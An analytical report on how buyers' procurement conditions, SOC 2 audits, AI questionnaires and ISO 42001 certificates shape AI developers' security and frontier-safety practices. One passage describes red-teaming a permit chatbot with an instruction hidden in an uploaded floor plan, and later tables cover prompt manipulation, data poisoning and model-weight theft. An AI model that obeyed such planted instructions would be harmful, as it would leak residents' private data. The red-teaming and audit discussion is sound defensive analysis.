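# Procurement Requirements and AI Developers' Security and Safety Commitments

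## How a buyer's conditions can change a developer's practices

A procurement requirement is a buyer's condition that a supplier must meet to win a contract, keep it or be paid under it. Companies and governments set many such conditions when they buy artificial intelligence. A corporate customer may require a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses the supplier's security controls, and a United States federal agency may require a cloud service to have passed FedRAMP, the government's security assessment programme. Some conditions concern what the delivered system does, while others concern how the developer builds, tests, secures or governs its models. A developer that accepts a condition of the second kind makes a process commitment.

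Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, put US federal purchases of all goods and services at nearly $700 billion a year. In 2023 Senator Gary Peters said that over half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors. A large budget gets developers to consider a buyer's conditions, but whether they change anything outside the contract depends heavily on how much it costs them to treat one customer differently from the rest.

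### How organisations buy software

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. A full public purchase starts with a solicitation, often a request for proposals, in which the city sets out its needs and vendors reply in writing. Staff then score the replies. In one city, ten evaluators rated each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three for a live demonstration. Lawyers for the city or the vendor then draft the contract, usually from a template. The contract sets at least a price and a term. It may also set data security standards, give the city ownership of its data, or make the vendor pay if someone sues the city over a biased system. If only one supplier can meet the need, an agency may skip the competition and make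 a "sole-source" purchase.

Private buyers go through similar stages, but without the public tender. For American banks, the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, shared by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, describes a life cycle for these relationships that involves compliance, risk, technology and legal staff. The National Law Review lists its five stages as planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. During due diligence, the buyer's staff carry out a security review, checking the supplier's controls and its answers to a questionnaire. At renewal, the buyer can ask the same questions again, now with a record of the supplier's performance and the option of leaving.

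A buyer can introduce a process requirement as a question in the solicitation, a scored criterion, a contract clause, an annual report, or a condition of renewal. Introducing it earlier is generally better for the buyer. The cities in the study had to sign contracts before they could use vendors' paywalled systems, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but only after the system had caused harm.

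Many purchases skip most of these stages. When city staff buy cheap tools on a government purchasing card, the city accepts the vendor's terms of use. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding terms of its own. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Cities get free and low-cost chatbots this way, so a city may have set no conditions on the general-purpose models its staff use most casually. Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review outside the formal purchasing process. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones probably have fewer procedures like these.

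### Product requirements and process requirements

A city buying translation software might require a stated level of accuracy on its own documents. This is a product requirement, and the city can check it by running the software. The city might also require the developer to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before anyone outside the company uses it. This is a process requirement, which is harder to check because the translations may be the same whether or not the developer ran the tests.

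Trade lawyers have for years distinguished rules on a product's characteristics from rules on its process and production methods, as the WTO (2017) does in a text on technical barriers to trade. Some methods leave no physical trace in the goods, and Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021) gives products associated with deforestation as an example. Likewise, only some of an AI developer's practices leave a trace in the model. A rule about training data may affect a model's answers, so a buyer can partly check compliance from outside, but the answers won't reveal whether the developer follows a rule about who inside the company may copy the model.

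The *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, makes a related distinction between "enterprise security", which means protecting the supplier's own infrastructure and operations, and "product security", which means making the delivered software hard to attack. The two agencies think buyers rely too much on enterprise security, because most of the compliance standards they use cover it. But an AI developer's own infrastructure holds the model weights, the learned numbers that constitute a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A check on enterprise security may therefore be relevant to severe risks, if the assessor looked at the systems where the weights are.

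### What a buyer can ask for when it cannot test

Few buyers can evaluate a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, finds that federal purchasing teams typically lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information to judge a model's cyber capabilities. City staff are even less equipped to do this. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues that she did not really know what the risks of AI were, and vendors in several cases gave basic information only when asked. Vendors may also refuse such requests. Polsky and Doty describe a translation software vendor that would not disclose its accuracy figure during a competitive bid, saying it was proprietary.

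Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, think some AI systems are probably what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after consuming them. The risk of severe misuse fits this description well. A company can run a chatbot for a year without trouble and learn almost nothing about whether the same model would help someone attack a power grid. So the buyer asks about the process, including who tested the model, for what, and what happened next. The answers are a proxy for safety, since they can establish that a test took place but not necessarily that it was a good one.

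Evidence that a supplier meets a buyer's conditions comes mainly from attestations and independent audits. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it follows a practice, which no outsider needs to have checked. In an independent audit, an external examiner compares the company's operations with a standard. Attestations cost little, and their value depends on what happens to a supplier that signs a false one. Federal contractors can face liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, if a material certification turns out to be false. Private customers have to rely on their contracts. Developers are tempted to cut corners on safety work in particular. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that, because pausing development is so expensive, developers have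 strong incentives to comply only superficially with their own safety policies.

A buyer also chooses how much weight to give the evidence. Tillipman distinguishes a floor, which every bidder must meet, from a discriminator, which earns a bidder a better rating. For example, a buyer could require a published safety policy as a floor or award extra points for one as a discriminator. She considers the discriminator often more powerful at first, because suppliers start competing on it before anyone announces a mandate, and it can later become a floor.

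Government conditions can also reach a developer that has never signed a government contract, because contractors can pass them on to their suppliers. A flow-down is a contract term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors or suppliers. The US Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI", for example, flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even without a flow-down, contractors have reason to pass terms on, because they are responsible for certifications that depend on their suppliers' conduct. They may require a developer to cooperate with audits or report incidents as a term of buying access to its model.

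### The developer's choice

A developer can meet a process requirement by building a segregated offering, which is a separate version or environment for the buyer who asked, or by adopting the practice across the company. Siegmann and Anderljung analyzed the same choice for companies that face European Union regulation. Their reasoning also applies to purchasing, except that a law covers everything sold in the jurisdiction, while a buyer's condition covers only that buyer's contract.

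The stake is the profit that the developer would otherwise put at risk:

profit at risk = sales to the buyers concerned × profit margin × added chance of losing those sales

The developer complies if this exceeds the cost of segregated or company-wide compliance, whichever is lower, over the same period. The practice spreads to other customers only if the company-wide route is cheaper. Spillover is the spread of a practice to customers, products or firms on which no buyer imposed it.

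A hypothetical developer has $2 billion of sales to buyers who want a new practice, earns a 40% margin on those sales, and thinks that refusing would raise its chance of losing them by 10 percentage points. Refusing would therefore reduce its expected profit by $2 billion × 0.4 × 0.1 = $80 million. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for buyers half as large.

| Hypothetical requirement | Segregated cost | Company-wide cost | Outcome with $80 million at risk | Outcome with $40 million at risk |
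|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host the buyer's data under stricter controls | $30 million | $50 million | Complies, segregated | Complies, segregated |
| Change how the model is trained | $500 million | $50 million | Complies, company-wide | Does not comply |

The hosting rule stays segregated because the developer can leave the model as it is and set up separate servers. To confine the training rule to one customer, the developer would have to train and maintain a second model, so it is far cheaper to change the one that everybody uses. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". The earlier in development two versions diverge, the more work the company has to do twice. Late changes cost less to confine. Tesla, for example, cut back its driver-assistance functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Some training rules may also need only late changes,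 if the developer can satisfy them by adjusting a finished model, and then the $500 million figure would not apply.

A larger buyer can get a developer to comply when it would otherwise refuse, but by this calculation the buyer's size does not change which of the two routes is cheaper. Doubling the money at risk led the developer to adopt the training rule company-wide instead of refusing it, but the developer still applied the hosting rule only in a separate environment. A second buyer could change that. If two customers each insist on their own isolated environment, the segregated route costs $60 million, and company-wide adoption is cheaper at $50 million, so long as it satisfies both. If they agree to share an environment, the cost stays nearer $30 million and the developer keeps the hosting rule confined to that environment.

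A developer can cheaply extend a practice to all its customers if most of the cost is fixed, but doing so is expensive if the practice needs staff in proportion to the number of customers, as content moderation does. A developer that already runs a separate version for one group of customers will find it easier to meet the next requirement in that version too.

Polsky and Doty assume that technology firms cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions. That looks wrong for a hosting rule, but it is closer to right for requirements that affect training, and occasionally for those that affect ordinary features. Tillipman recalls that when federal law required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities could use, vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into everything than to keep separate federal and commercial lines. Studies of competition between countries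 give a reason not to generalise from such product cases. Holzinger and Knill (2004) cite work showing that races to the top are more likely than races to the bottom for product standards, and they criticise the standard theory for not distinguishing product standards from process standards.

The calculation omits several possibilities. A developer may refuse a profitable contract because it objects to a term or fears the precedent. It may lobby to change the requirement, as defence contractors did with the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, which they narrowed and delayed for years. It may also sign a false attestation. If being caught would cost the developer $200 million and the chance of being caught is one in ten (hypothetical figures again), lying has an expected cost of $20 million, less than the cheapest honest option in the table. An independent audit raises that expected cost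 by making the developer more likely to be caught.

Concern for its reputation, however, can discourage a developer from protecting government customers better than everyone else, because customers and journalists dislike double standards. Siegmann and Anderljung point to criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They expect AI companies to be especially exposed to such criticism, partly because their own employees protest.

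### The case for purchasing as AI governance

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that purchasing deserves a place beside regulation, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. Their starting point is that uncertainty about AI risk keeps companies from adopting the technology. They express a firm's view of an AI investment as a risk-adjusted value:

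RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, and λ is the buyer's aversion to risk. If a buyer with a λ of 0.5 expects $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $6 million, the system is worth $7 million to it. Evidence from the supplier that halves the standard deviation raises that value to $8.5 million. The supplier can then charge up to $1.5 million more, or use the added value as an advantage over its rivals. Suppliers that reduce risk then win contracts, and competitors copy them.

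They cite the US military as a precedent, since it has an annual budget of $916 billion and its purchasing rules shape how its suppliers work. They also cite Walmart and Apple, which set labour and environmental conditions throughout their supply chains. They suggest a counterpart to the American "510(k)" procedure, under which a medical device gets faster clearance if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An AI supplier that met predefined risk benchmarks would similarly find it easier to win contracts. The comparison somewhat overstates the power of purchasing, since device clearance is a regulator's decision and binds sellers whoever their customers are.

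The scheme depends on usable safety metrics. Tomei and colleagues call universally applicable safety and reliability metrics imperative and say that more are needed. Inconsistent metrics have hurt funds that invest on environmental and social criteria by encouraging superficial compliance, and Tomei and colleagues want to avoid an equivalent "safety washing". They also cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs takes a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%, so demanding minimum requirements could leave only the largest developers able to compete.

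A deeper problem with the formula is that E(X) is the buyer's private return. Tomei and colleagues note that it excludes harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. A bank that buys a chatbot stands to lose if the supplier leaks its customers' data, but it loses little more than anyone else if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Buyers therefore have a strong self-interested reason to ask about data security and a weak one to ask about catastrophic misuse. A government responsible for public safety has more reason to ask about misuse, at least in principle. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

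### Five elements of a safety framework

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy naming dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards or pauses that follow. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which also reports that the documents increasingly share a structure but differ in terminology and in how specific they are. A buyer who simply asks whether a supplier has a framework may get "yes" from two companies that have promised quite different things. Five elements give a more exact test of whether a procurement requirement reaches frontier safety:

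- Dangerous-capability tests. The developer checks whether a model can give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, or acts outside its authorised scope. If all customers share one model, tests run for one buyer cover the others too.
- Thresholds that trigger action. The developer states in advance which results oblige it to add safeguards, delay a release or stop. A buyer who asks only whether testing took place has not asked for this.
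- Protection of model weights. Stronger locks on the copy in a buyer's own environment do nothing for copies elsewhere, so a segregated offering gives only partial protection against theft.
- Controls on internal use. These govern what the developer's own staff and automated systems may do with a model, including one that it has not released. They lie outside any delivered product, and buyers can easily overlook them.
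- Outside review or incident reporting. Someone independent examines the developer's safety work, or the developer tells outsiders when something goes wrong. The scope needs care here, because a clause that covers only incidents affecting the buyer's data would miss a dangerous failure in the developer's own laboratory.

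## SOC 2 reports and security reviews by corporate buyers

Suppose a bank wants to build a customer-service assistant on an AI developer's API, which lets the bank's software send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive a reply. Customers will type names, account details and complaints into the assistant, so the bank's security team reviews the developer before the bank signs a contract. The team typically asks for the latest SOC 2 report, answers to a security questionnaire, a summary of a recent penetration test (an attack by hired testers), a list of other companies that will handle the data, and a draft data processing agreement.

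Large developers prepare much of this material in advance. On OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, reviewers can read about the company's certificates and log in to get its SOC 2 report.

A provider without a SOC 2 report can lose a sale. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that some organisations use these reports to decide whether to begin or continue doing business with a provider. In June 2026 the compliance vendor Scytale drove an LED truck through New York Tech Week with the message "your prospect just asked for SOC 2" (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI*). Scytale claims that AI start-ups are losing deals, but the claim should be treated with some caution because Scytale profits when founders believe it.

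With an established developer, the problem is more likely to be in the report's details. The report may cover a different product or a period that ended too long ago, or it may list a failure in a control that matters to the bank. The bank can then wait for a fix, send only less sensitive data, add a contract clause, or accept the risk and record why.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, writes the criteria for SOC 2. The supplier's managers describe the system, including its infrastructure, software, staff, procedures and data. An independent accounting firm then examines the description and the controls, and gives an opinion on both.

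The AICPA groups its criteria into five categories. Security, the only mandatory category, covers protection against unauthorised access. The company may add availability (the service works when customers need it), processing integrity (the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality, and privacy, which concerns personal information. OpenAI's latest report covers every category except processing integrity, which would be difficult to apply to a language model because its output is sometimes false.

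Kahn Litwin's *Understanding the Trust Services Criteria* lists nine families of security controls. Several, such as risk assessment and monitoring, concern management. The more technical ones cover access to systems, day-to-day operations and changes to software.

Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* describes two types of report. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they operated effectively. For example, a company may have a rule that it must close an employee's accounts on the day the employee leaves. For Type I, the auditor checks on a given date that the procedure exists and would work. For Type II, the auditor picks a sample of people who left over several months and checks when the company closed their accounts.

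The chance that an auditor misses a problem depends heavily on the sample size. If a company failed to close the accounts of 5% of the employees who left, an auditor who checks 25 of them has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding nothing wrong. If the auditor checks 60, the chance falls to about 5%. Type II reports list the auditor's tests and results but often omit the sample size unless a test failed.

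A failed test appears in the report as an exception, often with management's response. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the exceptions are not serious enough to keep the company from meeting one of the criteria. If they are, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, in the worst case, gives an adverse one. The bank's reviewer therefore has to read the test results as well as the opinion. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. A company can have a SOC 2 report even if the auditor found that its controls did not work.

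### The company chooses its controls and its boundary

AICPA's criteria describe results but, as Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, do not define the controls, so the company decides how to achieve those results. AICPA does publish "points of focus", characteristics that a good control would probably have, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every one. The company and its auditor instead decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria, and AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) acknowledges that this takes judgment.

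Two hypothetical developers could therefore both earn clean opinions while protecting their model weights quite differently. At one, twelve employees may ask to copy the weights, and two managers must approve each request. At the other, 300 engineers have standing access that one manager approved. The auditor checks whether each company followed its own rule and whether the rule is adequate for the company's stated objectives. An auditor might object to giving 300 engineers access, but the AICPA sets no limit on how many people can have it.

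A company that commissions a SOC 2 report chooses which systems, staff and data the auditor examines. Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), an auditor can assess an entire organisation or a single subsidiary or division. An AI developer can commission a report on its API and leave out the computers on which it trains models. It can also exclude, or "carve out", a supplier. If it carves out the cloud provider whose servers it rents, a corporate buyer needs the provider's own SOC 2 report to learn who can enter the data centre.

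### Which products the developers' reports cover

OpenAI's latest Type II report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and follows one for the first half of 2025. A bank reading it in late November 2026 cannot tell from it how the controls have worked since June. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement by management that nothing important has changed.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products and shows which of three audit programmes cover each one. The programmes are SOC 2 Type II and the international standards ISO 27001, on information security, and ISO 27701, on privacy. Six products have all three: the API, the coding assistant Codex, and the enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT Business and Presence, a service for running voice and chat agents, have two each. The list omits the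 free and individual paid versions of ChatGPT. The bank in the example would be covered because it is buying the API, but its employees' personal ChatGPT accounts would not be on the list.

Anthropic reports SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001, and ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI) for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. It refers users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to a separate page, including those who use its coding tool, Claude Code, through one of these plans.

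Neither company's list mentions training clusters or model weights, but the lists cover only products, so the auditors may still have examined them. The system description in the full report would show whether they did, and a prospective customer can ask to see it. The developer's servers must load the weights to answer an API call, so the audit probably covers the copies on those servers. It is less likely to cover copies on research machines or models the developer has not yet released.

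Consumers may still benefit from controls that corporate buyers asked for. If the same engineers run the business and consumer versions of ChatGPT, closing a departing engineer's accounts protects both. Data handling is easier to separate, because a developer can delete a bank's conversations on a different schedule from everyone else's. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, applies to ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI complies with it for the components that support delegated payments.

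Some developers let customers download their model weights. A bank that runs a downloaded model on rented servers needs a SOC 2 report from the hosting company. The hosting company has no reason to describe in that report how the developer trained or tested the model.

### What a questionnaire adds

The bank's questionnaire covers what the SOC 2 report leaves out. Two standard forms are common, and they spare suppliers from answering the same question in different wordings. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, produces the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), whose full version has hundreds of questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produces the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), a list of yes-or-no questions about cloud security. Suppliers can publish their CAIQ answers in the Alliance's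 STAR registry, and OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists STAR among the programmes with which the company's practices align.

The supplier normally writes the answers itself, which makes them attestations. Their value depends on how often suppliers with poor security answer "yes" anyway. Suppose a bank asks 100 suppliers whether they require every employee to log in with a second factor, such as a code on a phone. Eighty do and truthfully answer "yes", but ten of the other 20 also answer "yes". Since 80 of the 90 "yes" answers are true, a "yes" raises the bank's confidence that a supplier has this requirement from 80% to about 89%. If an auditor exposes eight of the ten false answers, 80 of the remaining 82 are true, and confidence rises to about 98%. If all 20 had lied, a "yes" without an audit would have left the bank's confidence at 80%.

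Those figures are hypothetical. Little public research compares suppliers' SIG or CAIQ answers with their later breaches, so the real figures are unknown. Such research would be difficult because suppliers usually keep their answers confidential, and buyers often hear only about the breaches that a supplier detects and admits. A supplier that answers "no" to many questions may also lose the contract, and then the buyer has no reason to keep track of it.

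### Allegations of fabricated reports

The audit improves on the questionnaire only if someone performs it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company gave customers evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent the results to firms that approved them without proper review.

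DeepDelver is a group of former customers who worked from a leaked internal spreadsheet, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. They said 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Some repetition is normal, because audit firms reuse templates and the criteria are the same for everyone. Identical test results at hundreds of different companies would be far harder to explain.

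These remain allegations from an anonymous group, and Delve has disputed parts of them. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are. The accusations concern Delve and the auditors it used, not the reports of OpenAI or Anthropic. But they describe a way the whole system could fail without the buyer noticing. In the example above, a bank that receives a rubber-stamped report believes it is at 98% when it is still at 89%.

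In February 2026, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, reported auditors' warnings that high-volume SOC work could reduce quality and objectivity. A vendor of compliance software may send many customers to one audit firm, which then has a financial reason not to disappoint the vendor. The journal's *SOC engagements* warns auditors against any arrangement that limits their ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

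AICPA's main check on audit firms is peer review, in which accountants from outside the firm inspect its work. From 1 June 2026, AICPA's staff intended to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A firm that does badly may have to revise its quality management or let an outsider review completed audits. This could deter careless firms, but it comes too late for a bank that has already signed a contract based on a bad report. IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable, so the bank has its own reason to ask who performed the audit and whether that firm had a conflict of interest. Mondaq suggests being suspicious when dozens or hundreds of companies all report zero incidents.

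### SOC 2 and frontier safety

Even a scrupulous SOC 2 audit covers little of what a safety framework contains.

| Element of a safety framework | Position under the current SOC 2 criteria |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | No requirement |
| Thresholds that trigger action | No requirement. The company must control changes to its systems, but need not make a release depend on a model's capabilities |
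| Protection of model weights | Partial. Access controls, logging and incident response apply to copies inside the boundary |
| Controls on internal use | Slight. The company must control who has access, but need not limit what authorised staff do with an unreleased model |
| Outside review or incident reporting | Outside review of security controls only. Incident procedures address security failures, not dangerous behaviour by a model |

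Of AI developers' security and safety commitments, SOC 2 is most relevant to protecting model weights. A Type II audit gives a company reason to restrict access, keep logs and follow its incident plan throughout the year, because the auditor may later ask for records from any month. These practices should help against a careless employee or an ordinary criminal. The audit is much weaker evidence of protection against a foreign intelligence service, partly because the auditor checks records and does not test whether the weights can be stolen.

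*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a revision that AICPA proposed on 28 October 2026. The revision would add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, prompt manipulation (inputs that trick a model into misbehaving) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the changes, the revised criteria will apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier.

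Most of these topics concern the reliability and security of a deployed system. Umesh's list does not include tests of whether a system helps with weapons, or thresholds for stopping a release. "AI governance" is broad enough that a developer could present its safety framework as a control, and the auditor could then test whether staff had followed it. But if AICPA keeps its present approach to points of focus, a developer could also satisfy the criteria without including that framework.

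A second proposal may matter as much to a buyer concerned about model weights. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that AICPA also wants to revise the criteria for management's description of the system, from which readers learn what the auditor examined. If AICPA required AI developers to state whether the system boundary includes their training clusters and unreleased models, buyers would no longer have to infer it.

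Buyers don't have to wait for AICPA to add safety criteria. Accountants already produce "SOC 2+" reports, in which they test a company against additional criteria alongside AICPA's. A group of banks could ask a developer to have its safety framework examined this way, though they have only a weak financial reason to do so. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists such a report.

### Whether buyers caused the change

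Market participants say that customers drive demand for SOC 2 reports. Corporate Compliance Insights writes that procurement teams demand the report and sales teams race to get it. Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, gave a more mixed answer on *We Get Privacy*, a podcast by the law firm Jackson Lewis. Asked whether companies seek an audit to manage risk or because a customer requested it, he said it was "kind of all the above", drawing on some 3,000 conversations with organisations. He also said that the reports are typically for dealings between businesses, not for consumers.

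OpenAI's list of products fits that description, but it is weak evidence of how buyers affected the company's security. SOC 2 reports are meant to inform business customers, so a developer that protected all its users equally would still have reason to include only its business products. The list shows which customers wanted a report, and the controls may also cover products that aren't on it.

Buyers may have caused a company to commission a SOC 2 report without causing it to adopt the controls the report describes. A developer with valuable models has its own reasons to restrict access to them, and may have paid an accountant to document what it already did. To tell whether buyers changed the controls, a researcher would need to compare a company's controls before and after its first corporate customer asked for a report, or compare similar start-ups that did and did not face such requests.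 For the AI developers discussed here, the public evidence consists of testimony and correlation. Buyers probably have the largest effect on a start-up facing its first audit, which may have had no written access rules, and a smaller effect on a company that already had a security department when corporate customers began asking for reports.

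## AI questionnaires, vendor fact sheets and AI certifications

A bank can read an AI developer's SOC 2 report and its answers to a general security questionnaire and still not know whether anyone has tried to make the model misbehave. Buyers and industry bodies have therefore started to write questions specifically about AI. Some of these were added to older forms. For example, the 2024 edition of the SIG questionnaire gained a section on AI risk, based on a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, according to a guide from the vendor GLACIS. Other questions appear in new forms, and several new certificates cover only AI.

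Many of these forms and certificates touch on testing, which can mean quite different things. Suppose a small vendor connects a city's documents to a large developer's model to make a chatbot that answers questions about building permits. Red-teaming the chatbot means attacking it as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in an uploaded floor plan to see whether the chatbot reveals another resident's application. In a frontier safety test, the developer would instead measure whether the underlying model can help make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack, ideally with the model's usual refusals switched off.

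A good result on one of these tests is little evidence of a good result on the other. The permit chatbot may refuse every question that isn't about permits, but anyone with an API account can ask the same model other questions. The city also has much more reason to pay for the test attack on its chatbot, because it would have to answer to any resident whose application leaked.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire

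The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is an AI version of the CAIQ, the Alliance's form for cloud suppliers. A supplier answers questions such as whether it reviews its audit policies every year, and can add reasons and evidence. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the questionnaire has 320 questions, based on a list of 247 controls in 18 areas. The model security area has 13 controls and covers threats such as poisoned training data and theft of model weights.

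The Alliance also publishes guidance for auditors on how to check each control, with a separate version for companies that train models. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) mention red-teaming under several controls. For the four below, it appears in the advice to auditors, not in the control itself.

| Control | What the developer must do | What auditors should look for |
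|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Filter or block hostile input | Regular red-teaming with manipulated prompts, including prompts in other languages and media |
| Output validation | Filter or block unwanted output | Regular red-teaming for unsafe output and "excessive agency", where a system does more than it should |
| Penetration testing | Have independent third parties run periodic tests | Specialised tests or red-teaming for attacks that copy a model, reconstruct its training data or evade its defences |
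| Threat response | Rank threats by risk and reduce them | Red-teaming or penetration testing of the model's outputs |

A developer that fills in the questionnaire itself may never need the advice to auditors. It could probably say truthfully that it filters hostile input without having hired a red team. The tests in the table mostly check whether an attacker can trick or copy a model. Excessive agency is closest to a frontier concern, since frontier developers also test whether models act outside their authorised scope. But an auditor could accept red-teaming of a shopping assistant that had no means of causing severe harm.

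The guidelines are more demanding than SOC 2, which lets a developer leave its training computers out of the audit. The Alliance's auditors should confirm that independent audits happen at least once a year and cover the training environment. They should also check that the developer logs access to model weights, monitors for attempts to copy models in development, storage and live use, and records who enters the sites where it keeps its AI processors. These checks could protect models the developer has not yet released.

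The guidelines also address thresholds, but more loosely. A developer must have criteria for accepting new systems and versions, and auditors should check whether its security metrics affect decisions to release a model or withdraw an update. The suggested metrics include the rate of hostile prompts and how often the model's behaviour drifts. A developer could add a threshold for help with biological weapons, and an auditor could then check whether staff had respected it, but neither control requires the developer to have one.

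The amount of outside checking depends on the level of listing a supplier seeks in the Alliance's public registry. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* explains that a supplier gets a Level 1 listing by submitting its own answers. Level 2 also requires outside assurance, through a SOC 2 report or a certificate for ISO 27001 or ISO 42001, and scoring of the supplier's answers by an automated tool. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows that Anthropic joined the registry in October 2025. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports AI submissions from Anthropic, Microsoft and the customer-service software companies Sierra and Zendesk. Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the programme's launch.

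Even at Level 2, "yes" does not always mean that a control is fully in place. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a supplier may answer "yes" despite minor gaps if it documents them and sets dates for fixing them. This seems reasonable for a control on staff training but is riskier for one on access to model weights, because a thief may need only one gap. The buyer can at least read the explanation next to the answer. Microsoft, for example, has published its completed questionnaires for Microsoft 365 in the registry.

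The Alliance is now working on severe risks that its current controls do not fully address. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit spun out of the Alliance, runs the project, a "Catastrophic Risk Annex" announced on 29 April 2026 (Virtualization Review, *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push*, 2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* separates familiar problems, such as leaked data and bias, from irreversible harm to society as a whole, such as people losing control of an AI system. For the irreversible harms, the Foundation aims to write controls that auditors can test, and it promises to try them in real pilot audits (CSAI Foundation, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*). The work began in June 2026 and will continue until December 2027.

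The annex will give buyers who adopt it a ready-made way to ask about some frontier risks. But its existence is not evidence that buyers wanted it, because the project launched with backing from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports long-term AI safety work. The Cloud Security Alliance says the annex will focus on what people can test in production, which could exclude pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities and models that a developer uses only internally.

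### Certificates for AI management and AI agents

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard, in December 2023. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The Center for European Policy Analysis lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certified companies.

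Private certification firms audit AI companies against the standard, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those firms. The firms are fairly new to this work. Britain's national accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its own scheme only in January 2026.

An auditor can confirm that a developer has a process for assessing risk without deciding whether the developer should have released a particular model. CEPA notes that the certificate does not rule out misuse of Anthropic's Claude. Some large companies hold the certificate for only some of their AI operations, so a buyer needs to check which ones it covers, as with a SOC 2 report.

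Bregkou compared ISO 42001 with the Alliance's 247 controls and found that it fully covers 145, partly covers 97 and omits five. But she describes ISO 42001 as requirements and high-level objectives, and the Alliance's controls as instructions for carrying them out. Two developers could therefore meet the same ISO requirement with quite different amounts of testing.

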